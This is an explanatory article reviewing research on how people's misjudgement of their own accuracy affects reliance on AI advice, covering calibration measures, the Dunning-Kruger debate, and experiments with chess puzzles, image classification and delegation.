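# Correcting people's misjudgement of their own accuracy so that they rely on AI better

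## What it takes to know when to follow an AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may read a scan with a diagnostic model's verdict on the screen, or a loan officer may see a model's estimate of the risk of default. In most experiments, the AI alone does much better than the person with the AI, although the pair should beat either one alone because people and models make different mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) notes this result and attributes it to people ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice.

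To decide whether to take an AI's advice, people have to judge how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. Most attempts to help have focused on the first judgement, by displaying the model's confidence, describing where it tends to fail, or explaining its reasoning. The second has had less attention, though errors in it can do the same damage. People who underrate their own accuracy will tend to defer to the AI too often, while those who overrate it will tend to override the AI too often. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their scores did tend to ignore AI advice.

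Researchers in this field separate reliance from trust. Reliance is whether a person adopts the AI's advice, while trust is an attitude that experimenters usually measure with a questionnaire. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are You Really Sure?* that higher reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance. The discussion below is about reliance.

### How experiments measure reliance

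Most of the experiments use a two-stage procedure. Participants see a case and give an answer without help, then see the AI's recommendation and either keep or change their first answer. In the experiment by He and colleagues, for example, people read a short passage, answered a four-option logic question, and then saw the question again with the AI's pick and their own first choice. Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor system because they used it to study how one person (the judge) takes advice from another (the advisor). According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found a procedure of this kind in 20 of them.

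Many experimenters also ask participants how confident they are at each stage. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. Such ratings can show whether confidence rose or fell, but not whether it is too high, because a "5" doesn't correspond to any particular hit rate. To measure that, participants have to state the probability that a particular answer of theirs is right, which is what self-confidence means in the strict sense.

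The first answer is the valuable part of the procedure because it records what the person would have done alone. But answering before seeing the advice probably also changes the behaviour that the procedure measures. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, which He and colleagues summarise, used this step to make people accept bad advice less often, and it worked. Over-reliance may well be worse in ordinary use, where the AI's answer is often on the screen from the start.

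Two simple measures of reliance are the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose someone agrees with the AI from the start on 12 of 20 cases and switches to its answer on 2 of the other 8. The agreement fraction is 14 out of 20, or 70%, which looks like heavy reliance, but the switch fraction is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The person already agreed with the AI on 12 of the 14 matching decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* prefers measures of change because agreement can be coincidental in this way.

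Neither count shows whether switching was a good idea, so researchers also use the correct answers. Over-reliance is ending with a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and under-reliance is ending with a wrong answer when the advice was right. Under these definitions, a case counts as over-reliance even if the person and the AI made the same mistake independently and the advice changed nothing. A stricter pair of measures from Schemmer and colleagues avoids this by including only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases that end right among those where the person started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share that end right among those where the person started right and the AI was wrong.

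Terms are not used consistently, even within one paper. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" in their main table for any wrong final answer after wrong advice, but in their appendix only for correct first answers that the person changed to wrong ones. Readers therefore can't compare over-reliance rates from different experiments without first checking the formulas.

A higher overall share of correct decisions doesn't always mean that people are judging an AI's advice better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input, with the amount of detail varied across four groups. Participants took correct advice or rejected wrong advice on 61.8% of trials when they saw the bare recommendation, and on 66.9% when they got separate advice for each kind of input plus explanations. The analysis showed that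 they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They did better only because they followed the AI more often, and it was right on 75% of trials. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the right recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones, a fairly small difference. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%, better than any of the four groups managed.

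### Following whoever is likelier to be right

When a person and an AI disagree, the person does best to follow whoever is more likely to be right on that kind of case. This comparison rule holds even if the two tend to fail together. Suppose that on some kind of case the person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and both at once with probability b. When both are right they agree, so the probability that they disagree and the person is right is h − b, and the probability that they disagree and the AI is right is a − b. Since b is subtracted from both, the person is more likely than the AI to be right in a disagreement exactly when h is larger than a.

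Suppose a user is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, the AI is right on 70% of both, and half the cases are easy. Working alone, the user and the AI are each right on 70% of cases overall. A user who applies the rule keeps their own answer on the easy cases (90%) and takes the AI's on the hard ones (70%), so they are right on 80% overall, ten points more than either alone.

Whether the user gets those ten points depends on how accurate they think they are. Suppose they know that the AI is right 70% of the time.

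A user who believes they are right 80% of the time on every kind of case will trust themselves over the AI whenever they disagree, so they keep all their own answers and get 70% right. A user who believes they are right 60% of the time on every kind of case always defers to the AI and also gets 70% right. The overconfident user misses the AI's help on the hard cases, while the underconfident user makes no use of their own skill on the easy ones.

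Telling both users that their true hit rate is 70% corrects their average but doesn't help them decide when to follow the AI. They now believe that they and the AI are equally good on every case, so when they disagree with it they may as well toss a coin. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the errors of the user and the AI are independent within each kind of case. Out of 500 easy cases, they will disagree on 170, and the user will be right on 135 of those. Out of 500 hard cases, they will disagree on 250, and the AI will be right on 175 of those. Across all 420 disagreements, the user and the AI are each right on 210, so a user has a reason to prefer one over the other only if they can tell easy cases from hard ones.

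The user lacks discrimination, the ability to be more confident on the cases they get right than on those they get wrong. Knowing one's average accuracy is a separate skill, and without discrimination it doesn't help the user decide when to follow the AI. This distinction matters a good deal in the experiments on performance feedback, because the easiest feedback to give is a total score, which shows people only their average accuracy.

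The same 1,000 cases show that the switch fraction is a poor guide to accuracy. A user who applies the rule perfectly switches on the 250 hard cases among the 420 disagreements, about 60%, and reaches 80% accuracy. A user who switches on a random 60% of the disagreements reaches only 70%.

"Appropriate reliance" has two meanings that can conflict. He et al. define it as relying on the AI when it is accurate, then add that "when it is more accurate than the human" would perhaps be more precise. A user who follows the second definition perfectly still gets 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong. Of these, 165 would usually be scored as over-reliance and 35 as under-reliance, even though the user could not have judged better with what they knew. Some over-reliance in an experiment is therefore unavoidable when people follow a good but fallible advisor, and eliminating it would require them to know the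 answers already.

The ten-point gain in the example is the largest possible for this user. The table shows the same user with different AIs.

| AI's accuracy on every case | Always keep own answer | Always follow the AI | Choose by kind of case | Gain from telling easy from hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 0 points |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
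| 80% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The gain from knowing which cases are hard is largest when the user and the AI are equally accurate on average. It disappears once the AI matches or beats the user even on the easy cases, because the user should then always follow the AI. Misjudging one's own accuracy can still do a lot of harm at that stage. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a user who believes they are right 97% of the time keeps every answer and loses 25 percentage points of accuracy. To avoid this loss, the user only needs to know that the AI is better at the task than they are. More detailed self-knowledge helps only while there is some recognisable kind of case on which the user is more accurate than the AI.

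### Calibration, and why a good score can be worthless

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence. Researchers often plot this on a reliability diagram, with stated confidence along the bottom and actual accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident person's fall below it.

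To turn the diagram into one number, Ma and colleagues use the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

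Suppose a person gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets five right, then gives ten at 90% confidence and gets seven right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and 0.20 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A lower ECE is better, and zero means perfect calibration.

ECE is unreliable with so few answers. A person whose true accuracy at 60% confidence is 60% has only about a one-in-four chance of getting exactly six out of ten answers right, and any other result adds to their ECE. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, gaps caused by chance can't cancel out across bins, so short tests make people look worse calibrated than they are.

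A deeper limitation shows up when one computes the long-run ECE for users facing the 70% AI of the worked example.

| What the user believes about their own accuracy | ECE | What they do on disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 0.10 | Keep every answer | 70% |
| 60% on everything | 0.10 | Always follow the AI | 70% |
| 70% on everything | 0 | Toss a coin | 70% |
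| 90% on easy cases, 50% on hard | 0 | Keep on easy, follow on hard | 80% |
| 100% on easy cases, 60% on hard | 0.10 | Keep on easy, follow on hard | 80% |

Users with a perfect ECE reach 70% accuracy in one row and 80% in another. The last user is overconfident by ten points on every case but still chooses correctly each time whether to follow the AI, because their confidence falls on the right side of the AI's 70%. Calibration still matters. If that user said 100% and 75%, they would keep their own answers on the hard cases too, and their accuracy would drop to 70%. But an intervention that lowers people's ECE does not necessarily improve their decisions, so an experimenter who claims that it does needs to measure the decisions as well. Ma and colleagues also point out that ECE describes a whole task, while people decide about advice one case at a time.

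### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

Researchers can ask people how sure they are of each answer (self-confidence) or, after a set of tasks, how many they think they got right (self-assessment). Experiments on AI advice use both measures, and results from one don't always hold for the other. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cleared up much of the confusion in psychology generally by separating three errors.

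A student who thinks she got five questions right out of ten, when she got three, has overestimated her score. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she shows what Moore and Healy call overplacement. People who are too certain of what they believe show overprecision. In the standard demonstration, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, and their ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

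People often overestimate their performance on hard tasks but overplace themselves on easy ones. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. On average, participants slightly underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes, guessing 8.64 when they had scored 8.86. They were almost exactly right on the medium quizzes, and overestimated their scores on the hard ones, guessing 1.50 when they had scored 0.71. In the literature that Moore and Healy review, people rank themselves too high against others on easy things such as driving, and too low on hard things such as juggling.

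Their explanation needs few psychological assumptions. A person starts a quiz expecting some score, say five out of ten, and finishes with a gut feeling about how it went. That feeling is roughly right but noisy, so a sensible person's estimate falls between the expected score and the feeling. This estimate is too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. People know even less about how others did, so their estimates for others stay even closer to what they expected. After a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate others' scores more than their own and conclude that they did worse than average.

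Whether a group looks overconfident depends partly on how hard the task is, so a correction designed on hard problems could push people the wrong way on easy ones. And if the errors come from sensible guessing on poor information, there may be little bias to train away. Moore and Healy say that their theory gives grounds for pessimism about feedback, and average overestimation did not change over the six blocks of their experiment, although participants saw their true score after every quiz. That result is limited evidence against feedback, because difficulty changed unpredictably from quiz to quiz and one round's score was a poor guide to the next. Feedback on a series of similar tasks gives people more to learn from.

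They also warn about confidence in single answers, the measure behind ECE. If someone says they are 95% sure that absinthe is a liqueur and that number is too high, they may be overestimating how well they are doing, or they may be too certain of what they know. When a question has only two possible answers, their response doesn't show which. Asking people to estimate how many answers they got right over a whole set of questions reduces the problem, but a total doesn't show which answers to doubt, and people need to know that when deciding whether to follow an AI.

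### The Dunning-Kruger effect and the argument over it

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the people who most need advice are the least able to see that they need it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested people on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored higher than about 12% of participants but thought they had scored higher than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skill to answer a grammar question as to see that an answer is wrong, so those who lack it make mistakes and fail to notice them.

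If that is right, the weakest users would be the most likely to turn down an AI's help. Critics accept the pattern in the data but doubt the explanation for it.

The way the result is presented makes it seem more dramatic. An article in Fortune (2023) points out that the bottom quarter of any group must average about the 12th percentile on any test. It also reports that the best students rated themselves at the 68th percentile, only six points higher than the worst students rated themselves. Everyone gave roughly the same answer, a bit above average, which was much too high for the people at the bottom and too low for the people at the top.

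That pattern can arise without any difference in self-insight. If nobody in a group has any idea how they did and everyone guesses the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, overestimate by 37.5 points, and the top quarter underestimate by 37.5. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* attributes the pattern to what it calls double dipping, in which researchers use the same test score both to rank people and to work out how wrong their self-estimates are. Bad luck that drops a person into the bottom group then also inflates their apparent overestimation.

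Regression alone would make the lowest and highest scorers' errors equal in size, but in Kruger and Dunning's data they were not. If people also believe they are somewhat better than average, so that everyone guesses the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter overestimate their rank by an average of 52.5 points and the top quarter underestimate theirs by 22.5. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found, even though everyone in the example is equally unable to judge their own rank.

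Krueger and Mueller (2002) tested this account in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper). In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average belief. They found no sign, on any measure they tried, that differences in self-monitoring skill explained the errors. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gignac and Zajenkowski reasoned that if poor performers really have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely than those of good performers, and a plot of estimated against actual ability should curve. In a sample from the general public, they found much less of this than the 1999 account implies. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), a post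 on a statistics blog at Columbia University, remarks that if these analyses are correct, people have been making the point in good journals for nearly twenty years without it getting through.

Kruger and Dunning had replied in 2002 that regression did not adequately account for their data. The most careful defence of their explanation is Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021), which built both explanations into one mathematical model so that the data could favour either. In the model, a person starts with a belief about their own ability, takes the test, forms an opinion on whether each answer was right, and updates the belief accordingly. Each opinion has probability ε of being mistaken. If the person's chance of getting a question right is p, their chance of believing they got it right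 is (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p). People always know whether they were right when ε = 0, but when ε = 0.5 their opinions are no better than coin tosses, and their estimates hardly depend on how they did.

With the same ε for everyone, the model already predicts that low scorers will overestimate themselves, for the reason Moore and Healy gave. Jansen and colleagues compared that version with one in which ε falls as the score rises, which expresses Kruger and Dunning's idea mathematically. The two versions differ mainly for people with very low or very high scores, so a plot that groups people into quarters by score can't distinguish them. Jansen and colleagues therefore reran two of the original studies on a much larger scale, with 3,515 people answering 20 grammar questions and 3,543 answering 20 logic questions. On average, participants scored 10.2 in grammar but thought they had scored 12.5,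 and scored 9.5 in logic but thought they had scored 10.9.

In both studies, the model fitted better when ε could vary, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. In logic, the best fit had ε falling from 0.50 for a score of zero to 0.35 for a perfect score; in grammar, it fell from 0.45 to 0.35. These results seem to give the double burden some support. But letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Few people had the extreme scores on which the comparison depends, and all the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

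In the fitted model, ε was 0.35 even at a perfect score, which would mean that the best performers misjudge whether they are right on about one answer in three. This suggests that the difference between good and bad performers is not the main problem. Jansen and colleagues caution against tying their conclusions to any one parameter, since others in the model can produce similar patterns, so the figure is not a measurement of anyone's self-insight. Still, it fits the critics' original view that most people are poor at judging their own answers and the bottom group is only somewhat poorer.

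The dispute also affects what kind of help would work. If people overrate themselves because they started with too high an opinion of their ability, telling them their score should fix it. But if they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, a score will correct their average confidence without helping them decide whether to trust an AI the next time they disagree with it.

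## Chess puzzles: whether confidence in oneself or in the AI decides who is followed

The idea that people weigh confidence in themselves against trust in a machine predates research on AI advice. It comes from work on industrial automation, where an operator can leave a process to automatic controllers or take over by hand. Lee (1992) and Lee and Neville Moray (1994), in two works both titled *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated, partly automatic pasteurisation plant. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and the experimenters recorded which they used.

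Lee and Moray compared the ratings by subtracting self-confidence from trust. In general, operators used the automatic controllers when the difference was positive and took manual control when it was negative. For example, on a ten-point scale, an operator whose trust is 8 and self-confidence is 9 will tend to take over, while one whose trust is 4 and self-confidence is 3 will tend to leave the controllers running. This is the rule of following whoever is more likely to be right, but with people's beliefs instead of the true probabilities.

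Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the two beliefs equal weight, so one more point of trust has the same effect as one less point of self-confidence. The best-known experiment on this question with an AI advisor suggested that self-confidence is the one that matters.

### The chess experiment

Leah Chong, Guanglu Zhang and colleagues published that experiment in 2022 as *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the full design in a companion paper on the data, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence...* They recruited 100 people who knew the rules of chess and gave each of them three practice puzzles and 30 scored ones. The scored puzzles all came from a database of checkmates in four moves, which kept the difficulty roughly level, and participants had to find only the next move.

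On each puzzle, participants chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. The suggestions came from Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, but the experimenters controlled their quality. Good suggestions were the engine's top move, which always left the player with an advantage, and bad ones were its seventh-best move, which always left the player at a disadvantage.

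Half the participants had an AI that gave good suggestions on 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last ten. For the other half, it started at 20% and rose to 80%. The experimenters gave no warning of the change. Someone who always took the AI's advice would have made 18 good moves out of 30 in the first group and 12 in the second. Each good move earned five points and each bad one lost five. Participants won a cash prize if they scored more than 40, which took at least 20 good moves, so they had a reason to be selective about the advice.

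After each final move, participants learned whether it was advantageous. They then answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". These are ratings of general skill, not self-confidence in the strict sense, so they can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary from the lab that ran the study, reports that poor performance by the AI lowered participants' confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The later *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) puts the second result more strongly, citing the chess study for the suggestion that self-confidence may contribute more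 to reliance than confidence in the AI does.

### Who gets the blame for bad advice

Bad advice lowered people's confidence in their own chess, even though the AI was the one making the mistakes. The feedback probably explains much of this, because participants learned whether their final move was good but never whether their first one had been. A player who finds a good move, swaps it for the AI's bad one, and then reads that the move was disadvantageous can't tell that the first move was fine. They may conclude that the AI is weak, or that they are weak for not recognising its suggestion as bad. The fall in self-confidence suggests that participants blamed themselves at least in part.

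If bad advice makes people doubt themselves, and people who doubt themselves accept more advice, a poor AI could make its users increasingly dependent on it. The software scored both moves, so the experimenters could also have shown participants the score for their first move. Participants would then have seen when they had been right and the AI wrong, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that would have protected their self-confidence.

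The result also suggests that self-confidence is not purely a judgement about oneself. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives a clearer example. Participants working by hand rated their confidence in their decisions at 3.48 on average. Those who received feedback and used the more sensitive of two automated aids gave an average rating of 4, which was significantly higher statistically. With feedback and the less sensitive aid, the average was 3.3, not significantly different from working by hand. When people have a machine's help, some of the confidence they report in their own decisions may be confidence in the machine. An analysis that compares the effects of "confidence in self" and "confidence in the AI" can then attribute to the first an effect that is partly due to the second.

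### Whether self-confidence really matters more

The finding that self-confidence decides whom people follow did not fully carry over to the same lab's second task. Participants designed trusses (frameworks of bars, as in a bridge) with suggestions from an AI, aiming for a high ratio of strength to weight. Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI both affected whether people accepted the AI's input, but in opposite directions, much as Lee and Moray's subtraction would predict. The AI's accuracy did not affect self-confidence at first, but self-confidence fell when that accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved.

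The chess experimenters varied the AI's accuracy but did not separately vary how good participants believed themselves to be, so we can't tell whether self-confidence causes people to reject the AI's suggestions. It might predict rejection only because strong players, who will usually rate themselves higher, also have better grounds for keeping their own moves and are better at spotting a bad suggestion. To separate the effect of confidence from that of skill, an experimenter would have to change people's beliefs about their skill without changing the skill itself.

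Even with perfect measurements, there may be no general answer to whether people's confidence in themselves or in the AI matters more. Suppose someone always follows whichever they think is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. If they put the AI's accuracy between 68% and 72% depending on the case, and their own between 50% and 90%, their self-confidence will predict almost every choice they make, and their opinion of the AI will predict very little. If the two ranges were swapped, their opinion of the AI would be the stronger predictor, although they would be using the same rule. So when self-confidence is the stronger predictor in an experiment, the reason may only be that it varied more than confidence in the AI did.

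The chess result is harder to dismiss on these grounds than most results, because the AI's real accuracy shifted between 80% and 20%. But the comparison depends on how much participants' opinion of the AI changed, and twenty puzzles followed by ten gave them noisy evidence for revising it.

Other evidence suggests that reliance depends on how people's confidence in themselves compares with their confidence in the AI, rather than on either alone. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) describe their earlier modelling work, in which reliance depended on the gap between the AI's confidence and the person's. People were most likely to adopt advice when the AI showed high confidence and their own was low.

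### Confidence and hard cases

In studies where people rate each answer separately, the difficulty of the case alone could also explain why confidence and switching move together. Hard cases make people less confident and more likely to be wrong, which is a good reason to take advice. This is less of a problem in the chess study, because its puzzles were of similar difficulty and a player's latest self-rating before choosing a move came from the previous puzzle.

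The experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues illustrates the problem. They had 135 online workers each classify 192 photographs, distorted by varying amounts of visual noise, into categories such as "bear" and "oven". Participants answered once alone, marking their confidence as low, medium or high, and again after advice from one of three versions of an older image-recognition network. They switched answers less often when they were more confident, and more often when the image was noisier. Noise could have both lowered their confidence and made them switch more, so the link between confidence and switching doesn't show that confidence has an effect of its own.

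*What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* partly separates the effect of confidence from that of difficulty. Participants judged which of two displays of moving dots had a direction closer to vertical, rated their confidence, and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence predicted changes of mind better than task difficulty or the accuracy of their first answer did, so confidence is unlikely to be only a stand-in for the difficulty that the experimenters set. It could still reflect how hard a particular display was for a particular person, which experimenters can't set directly.

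In a more recent experiment with newer AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an answer from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from early 2025, or DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind. In the 206 cases analysed where the student's first answer differed from the AI's, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5.

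Cohen and colleagues summarise the trend with an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), which means that each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. These odds are the chance of adopting the answer divided by the chance of not adopting it. At the lowest confidence, the adoption rate of 81.8% gives odds of about 4.5 to 1. Four extra points of confidence would lower the odds to about 0.5 to 1, or roughly a one-in-three chance of adopting the AI's answer, which is close to the 35.9% that Cohen and colleagues observed.

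This is a large effect for such a small sample, and it remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether the AI was right, whether the student's first answer was right, and which kind of explanation the student was assigned. But those controls capture difficulty only roughly, because two puzzles that a student gets wrong can still differ a lot in how hard they felt. The researchers ran the analysis after the fact and label it exploratory.

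The experiment can't show whether self-confidence matters more than trust in the AI, because the statistical model included self-confidence but not trust. The interface gave every student the same figure for the AI's past accuracy, 76%, and the analysis included no rating of how much each student believed it.

The trend does not mean that the students' confidence served them well. They were right on only 37.0% of puzzles at first, although their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. Claude had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%) in Cohen and colleagues' check, and DCNet had averaged 87.9% on its test data. The AI was so much more accurate than the students that most of them would probably have done better to accept its answer every time, however confident they felt.

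### Whose confidence failed to predict switching

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed alongside AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues remark that confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers, which seems at first to contradict the findings above.

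They mean the AI's confidence, since the remark comes in their discussion of how an AI's displayed certainty affects trust. They give no coefficient for it. Players had good reason to pay little attention to the AIs' confidence scores. The agents came from different builders, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another, and choosing between conflicting answers by their scores worked little better than chance. An annotator watched the recordings and looked at the revised answers in which a team had a real choice to make. The annotator attributed only about 2% of them to the scores and about 55% to agreement between the two AIs.

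The players' own confidence was strongly related to their mistakes, as a separate breakdown shows.

| What the team did | Team confident in its first answer | Team unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong and failed to take a correct AI answer | 16.9% of 178 cases | 1.1% of 820 cases |
| Was right and changed to a wrong AI answer | 1.3% of 632 cases | 8.8% of 34 cases |

Teams that were confident and wrong accounted for less than a fifth of the cases in the first row but about 30 of the 39 failures to take correct advice. Unsure teams more often made the opposite mistake of taking incorrect advice, though their rate of 8.8% represents only three cases out of 34. Both patterns fit the idea that overconfidence leads to under-reliance and underconfidence to over-reliance.

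The figures need some caution because the two rows add up to 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 bonus responses that Gor and colleagues report. Another reason is that the unsure group probably includes teams that had no answer of their own and so lost nothing by taking the AI's. That would make the contrast in the first row larger than the effect of confidence alone.

Players mostly ignored the AI's scores, but they responded to other signs of whether it was right. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was correct. So the tournament gives no reason to think that people decide whether to follow an AI only by how confident they are in themselves.

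### When people's confidence serves them well

People who follow their own confidence need good discrimination, and in some tasks they seem to have it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 online workers classify the same kind of distorted photographs, this time with the AI's advice on the screen from the start. People with the weakest AI, which was less accurate than they were, did better with its help than alone. With all three AIs, participants came close to getting every image right that either they or the AI could classify.

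One explanation from Tejeda Lemus and colleagues is that people are expert at recognising everyday objects and know when they can't make one out. The researchers also suggest that stating their confidence made participants think harder, and that feedback taught them what the AI could do. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

The feedback differed from the chess study's, which may matter. After every image, participants saw the correct category while the AI's predictions were still on the screen, so they could check both the AI's answer and their own. The chess players learned only whether their final move was good, so they had to guess whether a mistake had started with them or with the AI.

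## Image classification: why people handed the wrong cases to the AI

The people who classified noisy photographs for Tejeda Lemus and colleagues seemed to know when they couldn't make an image out. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) also used photographs, but they concluded nearly the opposite. They studied delegation, in which a person either answers a question or hands it to the AI without seeing the AI's answer, and found that people delegate badly because they can't tell which cases they will get wrong. A longer working-paper version, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, describes the experiments and gives the numbers.

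### Four ways to divide 100 images

The task used 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose among ten categories, such as poodle, boxer and Siberian husky, with 13 example pictures of each. The AI was Inception v3, an image-recognition network from 2016 that only sorts images into categories.

In August 2018, the experimenters randomly divided 449 Mechanical Turk workers into three groups and paid them five cents for each correct answer. The first group worked alone. People in the second group could press a button marked "Delegate this question to the AI" for any image, and the AI's answer then counted as theirs. They knew the AI's accuracy from the start.

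The third group also classified every image alone, and the experimenters afterwards simulated an AI that delegated images to each of them. The network gives its best answer a score between 0 and 1, used as an estimate of its chance of being right. When that score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the simulation used the person's answer instead. Fügener and colleagues call this arrangement inversion.

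| Who answers | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which delegates to the person (simulated) | 87.0% |
| Whichever of the two is right, if either is | 89.9% |

People who could delegate images to the AI scored 2.4 points higher than people who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They would have scored higher if they had delegated all 100 images.

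The published abstract goes further and says that people did not benefit from delegating. That is probably too strong. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), the first draft of the work, includes an experiment with 604 workers that the revised working paper leaves out. There, being able to delegate raised accuracy from about 71% to 76%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. But people who delegated did not clearly beat the AI on its own in any of these experiments.

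### Dislike of the AI, or not knowing one's own mistakes

Fügener and colleagues compared how often people delegated each image with how hard it was, measured by the share of the first group who classified it correctly. If people knew exactly which images they would get wrong and delegated only those, an image that 20% of people classify correctly would go to the AI 80% of the time.

On the easier images, people delegated sensibly. According to the fitted lines, they delegated about 2% of images that everyone could classify and about 18% of images that 70% of people could classify. Beyond that point, difficulty made no difference, and they delegated about 17% of images that only 20% could classify.

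People might delegate too little because they dislike handing decisions to a machine (algorithm aversion). Or they might be willing to delegate but not know which images they will get wrong. The first experiment can't separate these explanations, because either one would lead people to keep images they should have delegated.

A second experiment, with 453 new participants and the same images, was designed to distinguish between the two explanations. Everyone had access to the AI and rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group received no further help. A second group was told to delegate an image to the AI unless their certainty was 4. For a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

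| | If people dislike the AI | If people don't know which images they will get wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between certainty and delegation | They keep images even when unsure | They delegate the images they feel unsure about | Delegation rose as certainty fell |
| Link between certainty and difficulty | Certainty falls as images get harder | Certainty is a poor guide to difficulty | Certainty followed difficulty only on the easier images |
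| Effect of explaining the rule | Little more delegation | Much more delegation, little more accuracy | Delegation rose from 13.1% to 34.2%, accuracy from 74.8% to 76.7% |
| Effect of enforcing the rule | Much higher accuracy than with explanation alone | About the same accuracy as with explanation alone | Accuracy was 77.5% |

The results mostly fit the second explanation. Average certainty was about 2.8 out of 4 whether 20% or 60% of people could classify an image, and rose to 3.9 for images that everyone could classify. People followed the rule when they learned it, but they applied it to unreliable feelings of certainty.

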